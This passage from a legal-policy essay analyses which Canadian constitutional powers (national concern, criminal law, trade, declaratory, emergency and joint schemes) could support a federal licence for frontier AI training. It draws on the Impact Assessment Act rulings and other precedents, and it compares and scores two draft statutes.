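| Sites and electricity | Grid connections, land use, noise | No effect, if the Act says so | No effect on sites, though cabinet could list AI systems that run the grid |
| Privacy | Consent, automated decisions, transfers out of Quebec | Evaluators may see personal data | Replaces rules on explanations and human review |
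| Public-sector AI | Ontario's disclosure and risk rules | No effect | Binds hospitals and ministries |
| Employment | Ontario's job-posting rule | No effect | Replaces it |
| Universities | Founding statutes, governance, much of the funding | Only runs above 10^26 operations | Any listed use, such as admissions |

The broad draft affects provinces most where they run their own public services. If a federal regulator could decide which triage software an Ontario hospital may buy, Ottawa would be directing a provincial public service, and no evidence about frontier models would justify that.

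### The Impact Assessment Act reference

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Impact Assessment Act* (2023) is the best guide to how a federal permission scheme can fail. Parliament passed the Act in 2019 to assess the effects of large projects, such as mines and dams, that cabinet had listed. The project's owner filed a description, and a federal agency decided whether to require an assessment. Any assessment had to consider a long list of factors, including health, social and economic conditions. The minister or cabinet then decided whether the project's harmful effects within federal jurisdiction were in the public interest. If so, the minister set conditions.

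Alberta's cabinet referred the Act to its Court of Appeal, which found all of it unconstitutional. On October 13, 2023 the Supreme Court agreed about the main scheme, by five to two. Chief Justice Wagner gave two reasons:

- Federal effects did not drive the decisions. Officials had to consider many factors, only some of them federal, and nothing told them how much weight each should have. They could require an assessment, or refuse a project, for reasons that belonged to the province. This gave them a "practically untrammelled power" to regulate projects as projects.
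- The Act defined "effects within federal jurisdiction" too widely. The definition went beyond the powers in section 91, and a prohibition in the Act depended on it, so Parliament was forbidding conduct it had no power to forbid.

Ottawa had based the scheme on four powers, including national concern. The Chief Justice would not extend the 2021 ruling to a project's greenhouse gas emissions in general, because that ruling had given Parliament power over carbon price floors only. A narrow matter therefore does not expand to cover related subjects, which should reassure a province worried that a training licence would grow into a power over AI.

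The majority also rejected two defences that an AI regulator might want to use. The first relied on the presumption that statutes are valid, but that presumption does not let courts rewrite a statute that clearly goes too far. The second was that judges could correct bad decisions later, but a law that exceeds Parliament's powers is invalid however sensibly officials apply it. Justices Karakatsanis and Jamal, who would have upheld the whole Act, thought courts should presume that officials would stay within the constitution, and should not strike down a law because someone could conceivably misuse it.

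The decision is easier to reconcile with the 2021 case than Chalifour and Wright (2026) suggest in *Environmental Federalism at a Crossroads*, where they see it as a troubling departure from that case's cooperative approach. Chief Justice Wagner wrote both majorities, and Justices Martin and Kasirer joined him each time. The carbon Act's text limited cabinet to pricing emissions, whereas the 2019 Act required decision makers to consider almost everything about a project.

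Later events are less reassuring for Ottawa. Parliament amended the Act through a budget bill in 2024 (JSS Barristers, *Reference re Impact Assessment Act (Canada), 2025 ABCA 289*). The new version counted only "non-negligible" adverse changes in areas of federal jurisdiction, and officials had to decide how significant those effects were before considering the public interest. Alberta's ministers called the amendments minor in the Government of Alberta's *Impact Assessment Act ruled unconstitutional* (2026), while Chalifour and Wright think many of them went further than the Supreme Court required. Alberta referred the amended Act to its Court of Appeal in November 2024.

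On October 9, 2026, that court ruled four to one that the Act was still unconstitutional. According to The Canadian Press, the majority held that the Act still let Ottawa stop a provincial project that had even the smallest effect on federal jurisdiction. The majority objected to "indefinite prohibitions on entire projects" where the government should have confined itself to the federal effects. In November, Ottawa decided to amend the Act again instead of appealing but gave no date for the new text, The Canadian Press reported.

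The Alberta opinion does not bind courts in other provinces, but it is currently the most recent appellate opinion on federal permission schemes. Wright told CBA National (*‘An abdication of constitutional authority’*, 2026) that the government was trading long-term legal certainty for short-term political convenience. In the same article, Alexandria Pike of the Canadian Bar Association doubted that a wave of challenges would follow. Drafters of an AI bill therefore have no Supreme Court answer on how small a federal effect can justify stopping a whole project.

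The narrow draft avoids the main defect. Its regulator can refuse a licence only for a serious risk of grave harm beyond the province, so the outcome depends on the federal concern, and "grave" is a much higher bar than "non-negligible". The broad draft repeats the defect almost word for word. It includes a list that cabinet can extend and allows refusal in the public interest.

Ottawa could try to distinguish the 2023 case. The Chief Justice accepted that where Parliament has power over an activity itself, it has broad discretion to regulate that activity and its effects. If frontier training became a federal activity, as flying is, the regulator could consider any aspect of it. But a court is likely to accept the matter only because its definition is limited to preventing grave harm across borders. A government that won on that definition could not then use the licence to decide whether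 a project was good for the economy.

### Choosing the safeguards

**An AI statute should include an equivalency rule** that lets a province with its own adequate licence displace the federal one. This would apply the carbon Act's backstop to training, and it answers the dissenters' objections as far as drafting can. The 2019 Act's substitution rule is a model to avoid because it accepted a provincial assessment only if the province considered every factor on the federal list, and the federal agency could still demand more information. The Chief Justice therefore concluded that the single assessment would be federal in substance. The test for AI should be whether a provincial regime achieves the same protection against theft, dangerous capabilities and loss of control, with the methods left to the province. The provincial regime would also have to count all of a training run split between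 provinces. The regulator should decide equivalency, using criteria in the statute and giving reasons that a court can review, since leaving the decision to cabinet would invite Justice Côté's objection again.

Ottawa could make agreements with provinces instead. ABLawg (2026), the University of Calgary law faculty's blog, described a draft agreement between Canada and Alberta for a single impact assessment process and noted that such agreements were once routine. Agreements help governments share inspectors and information, but a later Parliament can pass a law that departs from one, as the Supreme Court held in a 1991 case about Ottawa's cuts to its payments under a cost-sharing plan. A right written into the Act would protect a province better, though Parliament could repeal that too.

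The rule would make little difference at first. British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec all priced carbon before the federal Act, but no province licenses frontier training, so the federal licence would apply everywhere.

**Closed grounds for refusal.** This is the most valuable safeguard, because the 2019 Act failed in 2023 over its open-ended decision. The narrow draft already has it but lacks a deadline. The Chief Justice noted that the 2019 Act let cabinet extend the time for a final decision any number of times. For a developer already renting 50,000 chips at $2 an hour, each day of waiting costs $2.4 million, so a regulator could defeat a project by delay alone. The licensing Act should allow perhaps 60 days, with one extension of 30 on written reasons, and let the developer go to court if the regulator misses the date. Granting the licence automatically at the deadline would be simpler,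 but it would let a dangerous run start because an office was short of staff. To answer the Alberta court's complaint about indefinite prohibitions, an order to stop a run should lapse after, say, 14 days unless a judge renews it.

Exempting universities would do little to protect provincial power over education, because the threshold already excludes nearly all of them. The exemption would apply only to the few university runs large enough to pose the danger the Act addresses. A shared public computer with 20,000 chips could reach 10^26 operations in about 145 days at 40% utilisation, and stolen weights would be just as dangerous if they came from a university. An exemption based on who the developer is would also suggest that the Act's purpose was to regulate an industry rather than to prevent a danger. It would be better for the Act to state that it does not govern teaching, the publication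 of research findings or runs below the threshold, and to let universities use the exemption for harmless runs like anyone else.

Parliament could add a sunset clause, so that the Act expires after five years unless Parliament votes to renew it. This has limited constitutional value, because the federal power would remain after the statute expired. It could also encourage a province to argue that the problem is temporary and belongs under the emergency branch. The clause would mainly serve to make the government present new evidence about compute and capability before each renewal. A mandatory review every two years would do the same, without the risk that licensing lapses because an election delays the vote.

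**Severable parts.** In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld sections 81 to 91 of the Impact Assessment Act. They governed projects on federal land or outside Canada that federal authorities carried out or financed, they had their own decision process, and nobody had challenged them. Courts ask whether the valid part of a law can stand alone and whether Parliament would have passed it without the rest. An AI bill could similarly put training done by federal departments, or on federal land, in a separate part with its own definitions and regulatory powers. If a court struck down the licence for private developers, the government would at least keep rules for its own models. Severability does not make the licence less intrusive, and it does not justify including a doubtful clause.

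### Scores for the two drafts

The scores below run from 0, for a feature likely to get the statute struck down, to 2, for one that Ottawa could easily defend. The last column is for a statute with the earlier changes to the conditions and exemptions, as well as the equivalency rule, the deadlines and the separate federal part.

| Feature | Broad draft | Narrow draft | Narrow draft, amended |
|---|---|---|---|
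| Room for provincial rules | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Provincial subjects it enters | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Limits on official discretion | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Power to forbid what a province allows | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| What survives if the licence fails | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total out of 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

A judge would not add up points, and a single zero in the first four rows could lose the case. The amended draft still scores 1 for the power to forbid because no wording can remove that power. As long as Ottawa can refuse a licence, it can stop a training run that a province wants.

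These scores measure only the intrusion on provincial powers. A court would weigh that intrusion against the harm of leaving Parliament powerless. Showing that harm requires evidence that a province might host dangerous training, and that evidence is still missing. Delaying the licence requirement until such evidence exists would avoid any practical burden until then. But the federal power would still be permanent, so a court that heard the case early would be weighing a lasting loss of provincial authority against a danger that had not yet reached Canada.

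## Choose another federal power where national concern is too weak

Ottawa would have an easier case under a power that does not require proof that one province's inaction endangers the others. Section 91 contains several such powers, and section 92 contains one more. None would support all of the narrow draft as a permanent licence, but some come close, and a bill can rely on more than one.

### Criminal law

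Under section 91(27), Parliament may make criminal law for the whole country. Courts look for a prohibition, a penalty and a criminal purpose, such as protecting public safety, health or morality. The federal government does not have to show that the matter is distinct or that the provinces cannot deal with it. Provinces may still regulate the same activity for their own purposes.

Parliament can also criminalize conduct before anyone engages in it. The Assisted Human Reproduction Act of 2004 banned human cloning, although no verified human clone existed. Lee notes in *The Assisted Human Reproduction Act Reference and the Federal Criminal Law Power* that Quebec challenged much of the statute but accepted the cloning ban. The lack of frontier training in Canada badly weakens the national-concern case, but it would therefore matter much less under the criminal law power.

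A licence is harder to justify under the criminal law power than a ban. In the *Reciprocal Insurance* case (1924), the Privy Council struck down a federal law that made it a crime to make an insurance contract without a federal licence. Justice Duff accepted that Parliament could make corruption in municipal elections a crime, but said it could not use criminal law to take control of the municipalities. Lee concludes from this and later cases that Parliament may ban the harmful forms of an activity, and may let cabinet define them, but may not take over an activity that is harmless in itself to catch those forms. If the activity is dangerous in itself, Parliament may license it.

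*Hydro-Québec* (1997) is the best precedent for leaving the details to officials. The Supreme Court of Canada majority let ministers set the limits on toxic releases, but that scheme had no licences. In 2000 the Court upheld a licence requirement for firearms owners because it regarded guns as inherently dangerous. It added that cars are different, so a federal driver's licence would not be criminal law. The Centre for Constitutional Studies explains that the Court also accepted the firearms officer's discretion because the statute limited it.

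The Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2010) shows how easily a licensing requirement can fail in court. The Act required a federal licence to handle human embryos, eggs and sperm, or to combine human and non-human genetic material. Chief Justice McLachlin and three colleagues would have upheld all the provisions that Quebec challenged, reasoning that licences made the prohibitions more precise. Four judges saw the provisions as national standards for a branch of medicine and would have struck them down. Justice Cromwell cast the deciding vote to strike down the main licensing sections.

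One licensing rule, section 12, survived. The Act banned payments to surrogate mothers and to egg and sperm donors, but section 12 let a licence holder reimburse their expenses. Justice Cromwell treated this as an exemption from a valid ban. A drafter could structure the AI bill the same way, by making it a crime to create a model with a dangerous capability, as the amended narrow draft defines that term, with a licence as the only exemption.

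A province would answer that most large training runs have produced ordinary commercial products, and that the harm comes later, from thieves and attackers. Ottawa could reply that a stored rifle is also harmless until someone misuses it. But the firearms ruling described guns as a safety risk in "many if not all of their functions", whereas people mostly use a general-purpose model for writing, coding and research, which makes it more like a car in that respect. I think a court would be more likely to uphold a ban with conditions than a requirement to get permission for each run.

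Such a ban could forbid starting a run that could reasonably be expected to produce a dangerous capability, unless the developer takes the precautions set out in regulations. These could include most of the narrow draft's conditions, such as risk assessment, security for the weights, testing and incident reports. The regulator would lose its power to refuse a licence and would have to ask a judge for an order to stop a dangerous run. It might also find out about a run too late, so the bill would need to require notice before training starts.

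Supreme Court of Canada judges have not agreed on how serious the harm must be. In *Reference re Genetic Non-Discrimination Act* (2020), five of the nine judges upheld a federal ban on requiring genetic tests, or their results, as a condition of a contract or service. Three of the five held that Parliament needs only a "reasoned apprehension of harm", with no minimum level of seriousness. The other two relied on what they considered ample evidence that people were avoiding useful tests out of fear. The four dissenters found no well-defined threat and no evidence of one. Ottawa should therefore file the same evidence of danger that it would use for national concern.

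An AI bill could work in two stages, with cabinet listing a dangerous capability on published evidence before it sets any precautions. Cabinet already regulates toxic substances this way, first adding a substance to a list and then deciding whether to regulate it, according to the plain-language summary of a recent ruling on plastics (Federal Court of Appeal, 2026). In that ruling, issued in January 2026, the court reversed a 2023 decision and upheld a cabinet order that listed manufactured plastic items as toxic. Castrilli, a lawyer at the Canadian Environmental Law Association, thinks the case may yet reach the Supreme Court.

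### Trade across provincial and national borders

Section 91(2) gives Parliament the power to regulate trade and commerce, which courts have divided into two branches. One covers trade that crosses a provincial or national border, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act based most of its duties on this branch. The bill applied to businesses that designed, developed or supplied AI systems in the course of international or interprovincial trade. It also included a few offences based on criminal law, such as supplying a system while knowing it was likely to cause serious harm, if the harm then occurred.

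David Fraser, a privacy lawyer, told a House of Commons committee that limiting the bill to interprovincial activity left significant gaps. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said that Parliament has very little jurisdiction over a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. A small company in Nova Scotia or British Columbia that adopts an AI system would usually fall outside federal power too.

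These examples matter little to the narrow draft, because neither the researcher nor the small company would train above the threshold. But the same reasoning excludes a large developer that trains a model in its own data centre and keeps it in-house, since nothing crosses a border. A careless province would leave its neighbours most exposed in this case.

The trade power reaches a developer that tries to avoid a provincial licence by renting computers outside the province. If a Toronto company rents chips in Alberta, it is buying a service across a provincial border. Parliament could require the company to report the contract, and could probably forbid it from renting chips for a large training run unless it takes prescribed precautions.

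The federal power over imports could reach more widely, because Canada does not make leading AI chips. In *Caloil v. Canada* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule on where in Canada an importer could sell foreign gasoline, as part of Ottawa's control over imports. Parliament could make bulk imports of AI chips conditional on the buyer telling the regulator about any training run above the threshold. A province would object that a condition on how a company uses its chips years later has little to do with importing them, and it might well win. Permits for sending model weights abroad would be easier to defend, since Ottawa already controls exports of sensitive technology.

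Courts have enforced the limits of this branch strictly. In 1980, for example, the Supreme Court would not let Parliament enforce a federal grade name for apples sold within a single province. A drafter would need the other branch of the trade power to regulate a training run that involved no cross-border sale.

### Trade as a whole

The general trade branch lets Parliament regulate local business too, where the law deals with trade across the entire economy. Chief Justice Dickson set out five indicators for it in *General Motors* (1989):

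1. The law is part of a general regulatory scheme.
2. An agency oversees the scheme.
3. The law is concerned with trade as a whole and does not single out one industry.
4. The law passes the same incapacity test as under national concern.
5. It passes the same jeopardy test.

A law does not need to meet all five indicators. Monahan and Shaw, in *General Regulation of Trade Affecting the Whole Dominion*, think that the first two concern only the form of a statute and are little help in judging whether a problem is national. They stress Dickson's overriding question of whether the law addresses a genuine national economic concern or only a collection of local ones. Federal competition law met all five.

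The narrow draft would easily meet the first two indicators, and would meet the last two for much the same reasons as under national concern. Ottawa would not have to prove grave harm, so it would avoid its weakest argument. But the draft fails the third indicator because it licenses one activity that a handful of companies carry out, and it aims to prevent weapons and sabotage rather than to make markets work.

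The securities cases show how much the third indicator matters. *Reference re Securities Act (2011)* (McDaniel, 2012) explains that the 2011 bill met the first two indicators and failed the others. It failed the third because it regulated the daily business of dealers. It failed the fifth because its opt-in clause let provinces stay out, so Ottawa could hardly claim that a missing province would wreck the scheme. The narrower 2018 draft, limited to risks to the whole economy, passed.

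Federal lawyers could adapt the 2018 approach by regulating models that could disrupt banking, payments or power supplies across the economy. This might support cyber-risk rules for companies that sell access to such models. It would not cover biological weapons, and a developer that keeps its model in-house isn't trading in it. The Schwartz Reisman team preferred this branch to the one the 2022 bill used, but this branch supports only laws about commerce in general.

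The US Congress would not have to show that frontier training is a distinct matter. The Constitution lets it regulate commerce "among the several States", and since the 1930s the Supreme Court has read this to include local economic activity that, taken together, substantially affects interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the court held that Congress could ban marijuana grown at home for personal use, because it could affect the national market even if nobody sold it. A model trained for in-house use would be an easier case, since its developer spends heavily on chips, power and staff and competes with companies across the country. The spread of AI through the economy also strengthens the case for federal power under this test, but weakens it under Canada's national-concern test by suggesting that the matter has no boundaries. The US court has struck down federal laws on guns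 near schools and violence against women because neither regulated economic activity. Training frontier models is economic activity, so a federal licence would be unlikely to fail on that ground.

### Declaring data centres to be federal works

Section 92(10)(c) lets Parliament take jurisdiction over a work located entirely within one province by declaring it to be "for the general advantage of Canada". Parliament decides whether the declaration is justified, and courts have not required it to prove that the work matters to the country. Parliament has used this power hundreds of times, mostly for railways, though rarely in recent decades. Federal nuclear legislation makes this declaration for nuclear facilities, and the majority in *Ontario Hydro* relied partly on it.

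Grain elevators are the most useful precedent for a government that has lost in court. In 1925 the Supreme Court struck down a federal scheme that licensed them under the trade power. Parliament then declared the elevators to be works for the general advantage of Canada, and federal regulation continued.

A declaration has to cover a physical thing. In 1912 the Privy Council distinguished works from services, so Parliament could not declare "AI training" to be a federal work, but a data centre is a building full of machines. A statute could cover every data centre able to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. Using the same assumptions as the earlier example, the necessary number of chips is

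10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000

At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would draw about 45 megawatts. An inspector could check both figures far more easily than a company's training logs.

Once a data centre was a federal work, Parliament could require a licence for large training runs in it, including runs for in-house use, without showing grave harm to other provinces. But a developer could avoid the rule by training for longer in a smaller data centre or splitting a run between two. Lowering the size threshold would bring in ordinary cloud centres that mostly run websites and business software. If a developer linked smaller centres across a provincial border, Ottawa might argue that the network was already a federal undertaking, as interprovincial telephone networks are, though no court has applied that idea to a training run.

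A declaration also intrudes far more on provincial power than its purpose requires. Parliament would gain authority over the building and its operation, and after *Ontario Hydro* a court might extend this to labour relations there. Alberta, which is trying to attract data centres, would probably see a declaration as a takeover. The model's weights could leave the building in minutes, and the declaration would not cover them elsewhere.

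### Emergency powers

Parliament could enact the whole narrow draft, including the power to refuse a licence, if it were responding to a national emergency. The best precedent is the *Anti-Inflation Reference*, in which seven of the nine judges upheld wage and price controls under the lenient rational-basis test. The controls were set to end on December 31, 1978, a little over three years after they began.

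The Anti-Inflation Act's preamble described inflation as a matter of serious national concern and did not mention an emergency. Justice Beetz, who dissented from the result, thought Parliament must say clearly when it uses its emergency power. The majority upheld the Act anyway, but a drafter should use the word "emergency" and set an expiry date.

The emergency branch suits an actual crisis, such as the theft of a model that can disable power grids. Parliament might then freeze large training runs for six months while regulators examined security at every developer. Parliament would have difficulty defending even a temporary licensing requirement if the danger had not yet appeared.

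Cabinet can act faster under the Emergencies Act, a 1988 statute that lets it declare an emergency and make temporary orders. The government first used the Act in February 2022, against protesters who had blocked border crossings and central Ottawa. In January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal agreed with a lower court that the government's use of the Act was unlawful. According to the court's summary of the ruling, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the Act's powers "amount to a temporary amendment of the Constitution". The court found that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that there was a national emergency as the Act defines it, or that existing laws could not deal with the protests.

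CTV News' *Supreme Court to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court agreed on October 22, 2026 to hear the federal appeal. *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (Bronskill, 2026) reports that the government accuses the lower courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight". The outcome could affect how much latitude cabinet has in an AI crisis, where officials might have to act on incomplete evidence about what a model can do. The ruling will not change the test for a new emergency statute, because the dispute concerns the conditions in an existing Act. A declaration of the kind made in 2022 lapses after 30 days unless the government extends it, so it could expire well before a 90-day training run ended.

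### A joint federal and provincial scheme

Ottawa could also ask the provinces to legislate alongside it. Parliament and a provincial legislature cannot delegate their lawmaking powers to each other, but they can appoint the same regulator. Each province would enact the same licensing rules for training within its borders, Parliament would cover the federal aspects, and developers would deal with one office.

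McDaniel points out that the 2011 securities opinion left room for federal-provincial cooperation. Ottawa and several provinces then designed a shared securities regulator, and the Supreme Court approved the plan in 2018 over Quebec's objections. Even with the Court's approval, the governments abandoned the project in 2021, before the regulator began work.

A joint scheme could cover everything in the narrow draft, and perhaps more, since provinces could add rules on how businesses use the models. But provinces could refuse to join, or leave later. If Alberta stayed out, a developer could rent chips there, and the scheme would depend on the federal criminal and trade powers to reach that developer. Still, the scheme would cover most plausible training runs if the few provinces able to supply very large data centres joined.

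Ottawa can also attach conditions to its funding. For example, it could require security and testing in return for any future support like its funding for Cohere. Courts generally treat such conditions as spending rather than regulation, so no province would need to agree. But the conditions would bind only companies that accepted the money.

### The powers compared

| Power | What Ottawa must show | Best precedent | How much of the narrow draft it supports | Where it breaks |
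|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Prohibition, penalty, criminal purpose | *Hydro-Québec* (1997) | Most conditions, as compulsory precautions | Case-by-case permission, unless training is dangerous in itself |
| Interprovincial and international trade | The law regulates dealings across a border | *Caloil* (1971) | Cross-border chip rentals, exports of weights, perhaps chip imports | In-house training on a developer's own chips |
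| General trade | The five *General Motors* indicators | Securities reference (2018) | Rules on economy-wide cyber risk for companies that sell models | A licence for one activity, for reasons of safety |
| Declaratory power | A declaration about a physical work | *Ontario Hydro* (1993) | The licence, in large data centres | Small or divided sites, and heavy intrusion on provinces |
| Emergency branch | A rational basis for finding a crisis | *Anti-Inflation Reference* (1976) | All of it, temporarily | Permanent or purely preventive rules |
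| Joint scheme | Agreement among governments | Securities reference (2018) | All of it, in provinces that join | Provinces that refuse or withdraw |

Criminal law is the strongest alternative for permanent rules among the powers Ottawa can use alone. It covers in-house training, requires no evidence that a province has failed to act, and leaves provincial law in place.

### Pleading several powers together

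Federal lawyers should defend a bill under every power that plausibly supports it. Lee notes that Ottawa chose to rely on criminal law alone in the 2010 reproduction case, so the sections that failed under that power had no other support. Ottawa made a similar choice in the 2011 securities reference, where the Court considered only the general trade branch. McDaniel observes that the Court left open whether the cross-border branch or the POGG power could have supported the bill.

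Citing an additional power will not save a statute that goes too far. The Impact Assessment Act failed in 2023 even though Ottawa had cited four powers to support it. A broad claim can also weaken a narrower one. In the Alberta Court of Appeal's *Reference Re Firearms Act (Can.)* (1998), Ottawa defended gun licensing under the POGG power as well as criminal law. Chief Justice Fraser doubted the POGG argument without deciding the point. She worried that it would stop provinces from legislating even on other aspects of gun licensing. Federal lawyers defending an AI bill should therefore argue criminal law first and national concern in the alternative.

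The arguments for each power must also rest on the same description of the law's main thrust. "Preventing grave harm from models with dangerous capabilities" suits both criminal law and national concern. Describing the law as a way to protect markets or help Canadian companies compete might support the trade argument, but it would weaken the other two.

### Splitting the statute

For that reason the trade provisions need a part of their own. A bill could have four parts, each with its own purpose clause, regulation-making power and penalties:

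1. **Crimes.** Parliament would forbid anyone to start a dangerous training run, or to keep or transfer a model with a dangerous capability, without the prescribed precautions. This part would rest on criminal law and could take effect immediately.
2. **Border rules.** Companies would need permits to export the weights of listed models, and would have to report large cross-border rentals of computing power. This part would rest on trade and could also take effect immediately.
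3. **The licence.** The narrow draft's requirement of permission before training would rest on national concern, with criminal law in the alternative. It would wait until the regulator published evidence that a covered run was likely in Canada.
4. **Federal training.** Federal departments, and developers on federal land, would follow the same safety rules under Ottawa's power over its own operations and property.

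The shared provisions need as much care as the parts themselves. In 2010 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the reproduction statute's inspection powers only so far as they related to its valid sections. The agency meant to issue licences lost most of its purpose, and Parliament abolished it in 2012. An AI regulator should have separate inspection powers for each part, so that it could still enforce the criminal prohibitions and the border rules if the courts struck down the licensing part.

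The declaration over data centres should stay out of this bill. If it were included, Ottawa would be arguing in court for only a narrow safety power while claiming authority over whole buildings and perhaps their workers. If the licence failed, Parliament could make the declaration in a separate statute, as it did with grain elevators.
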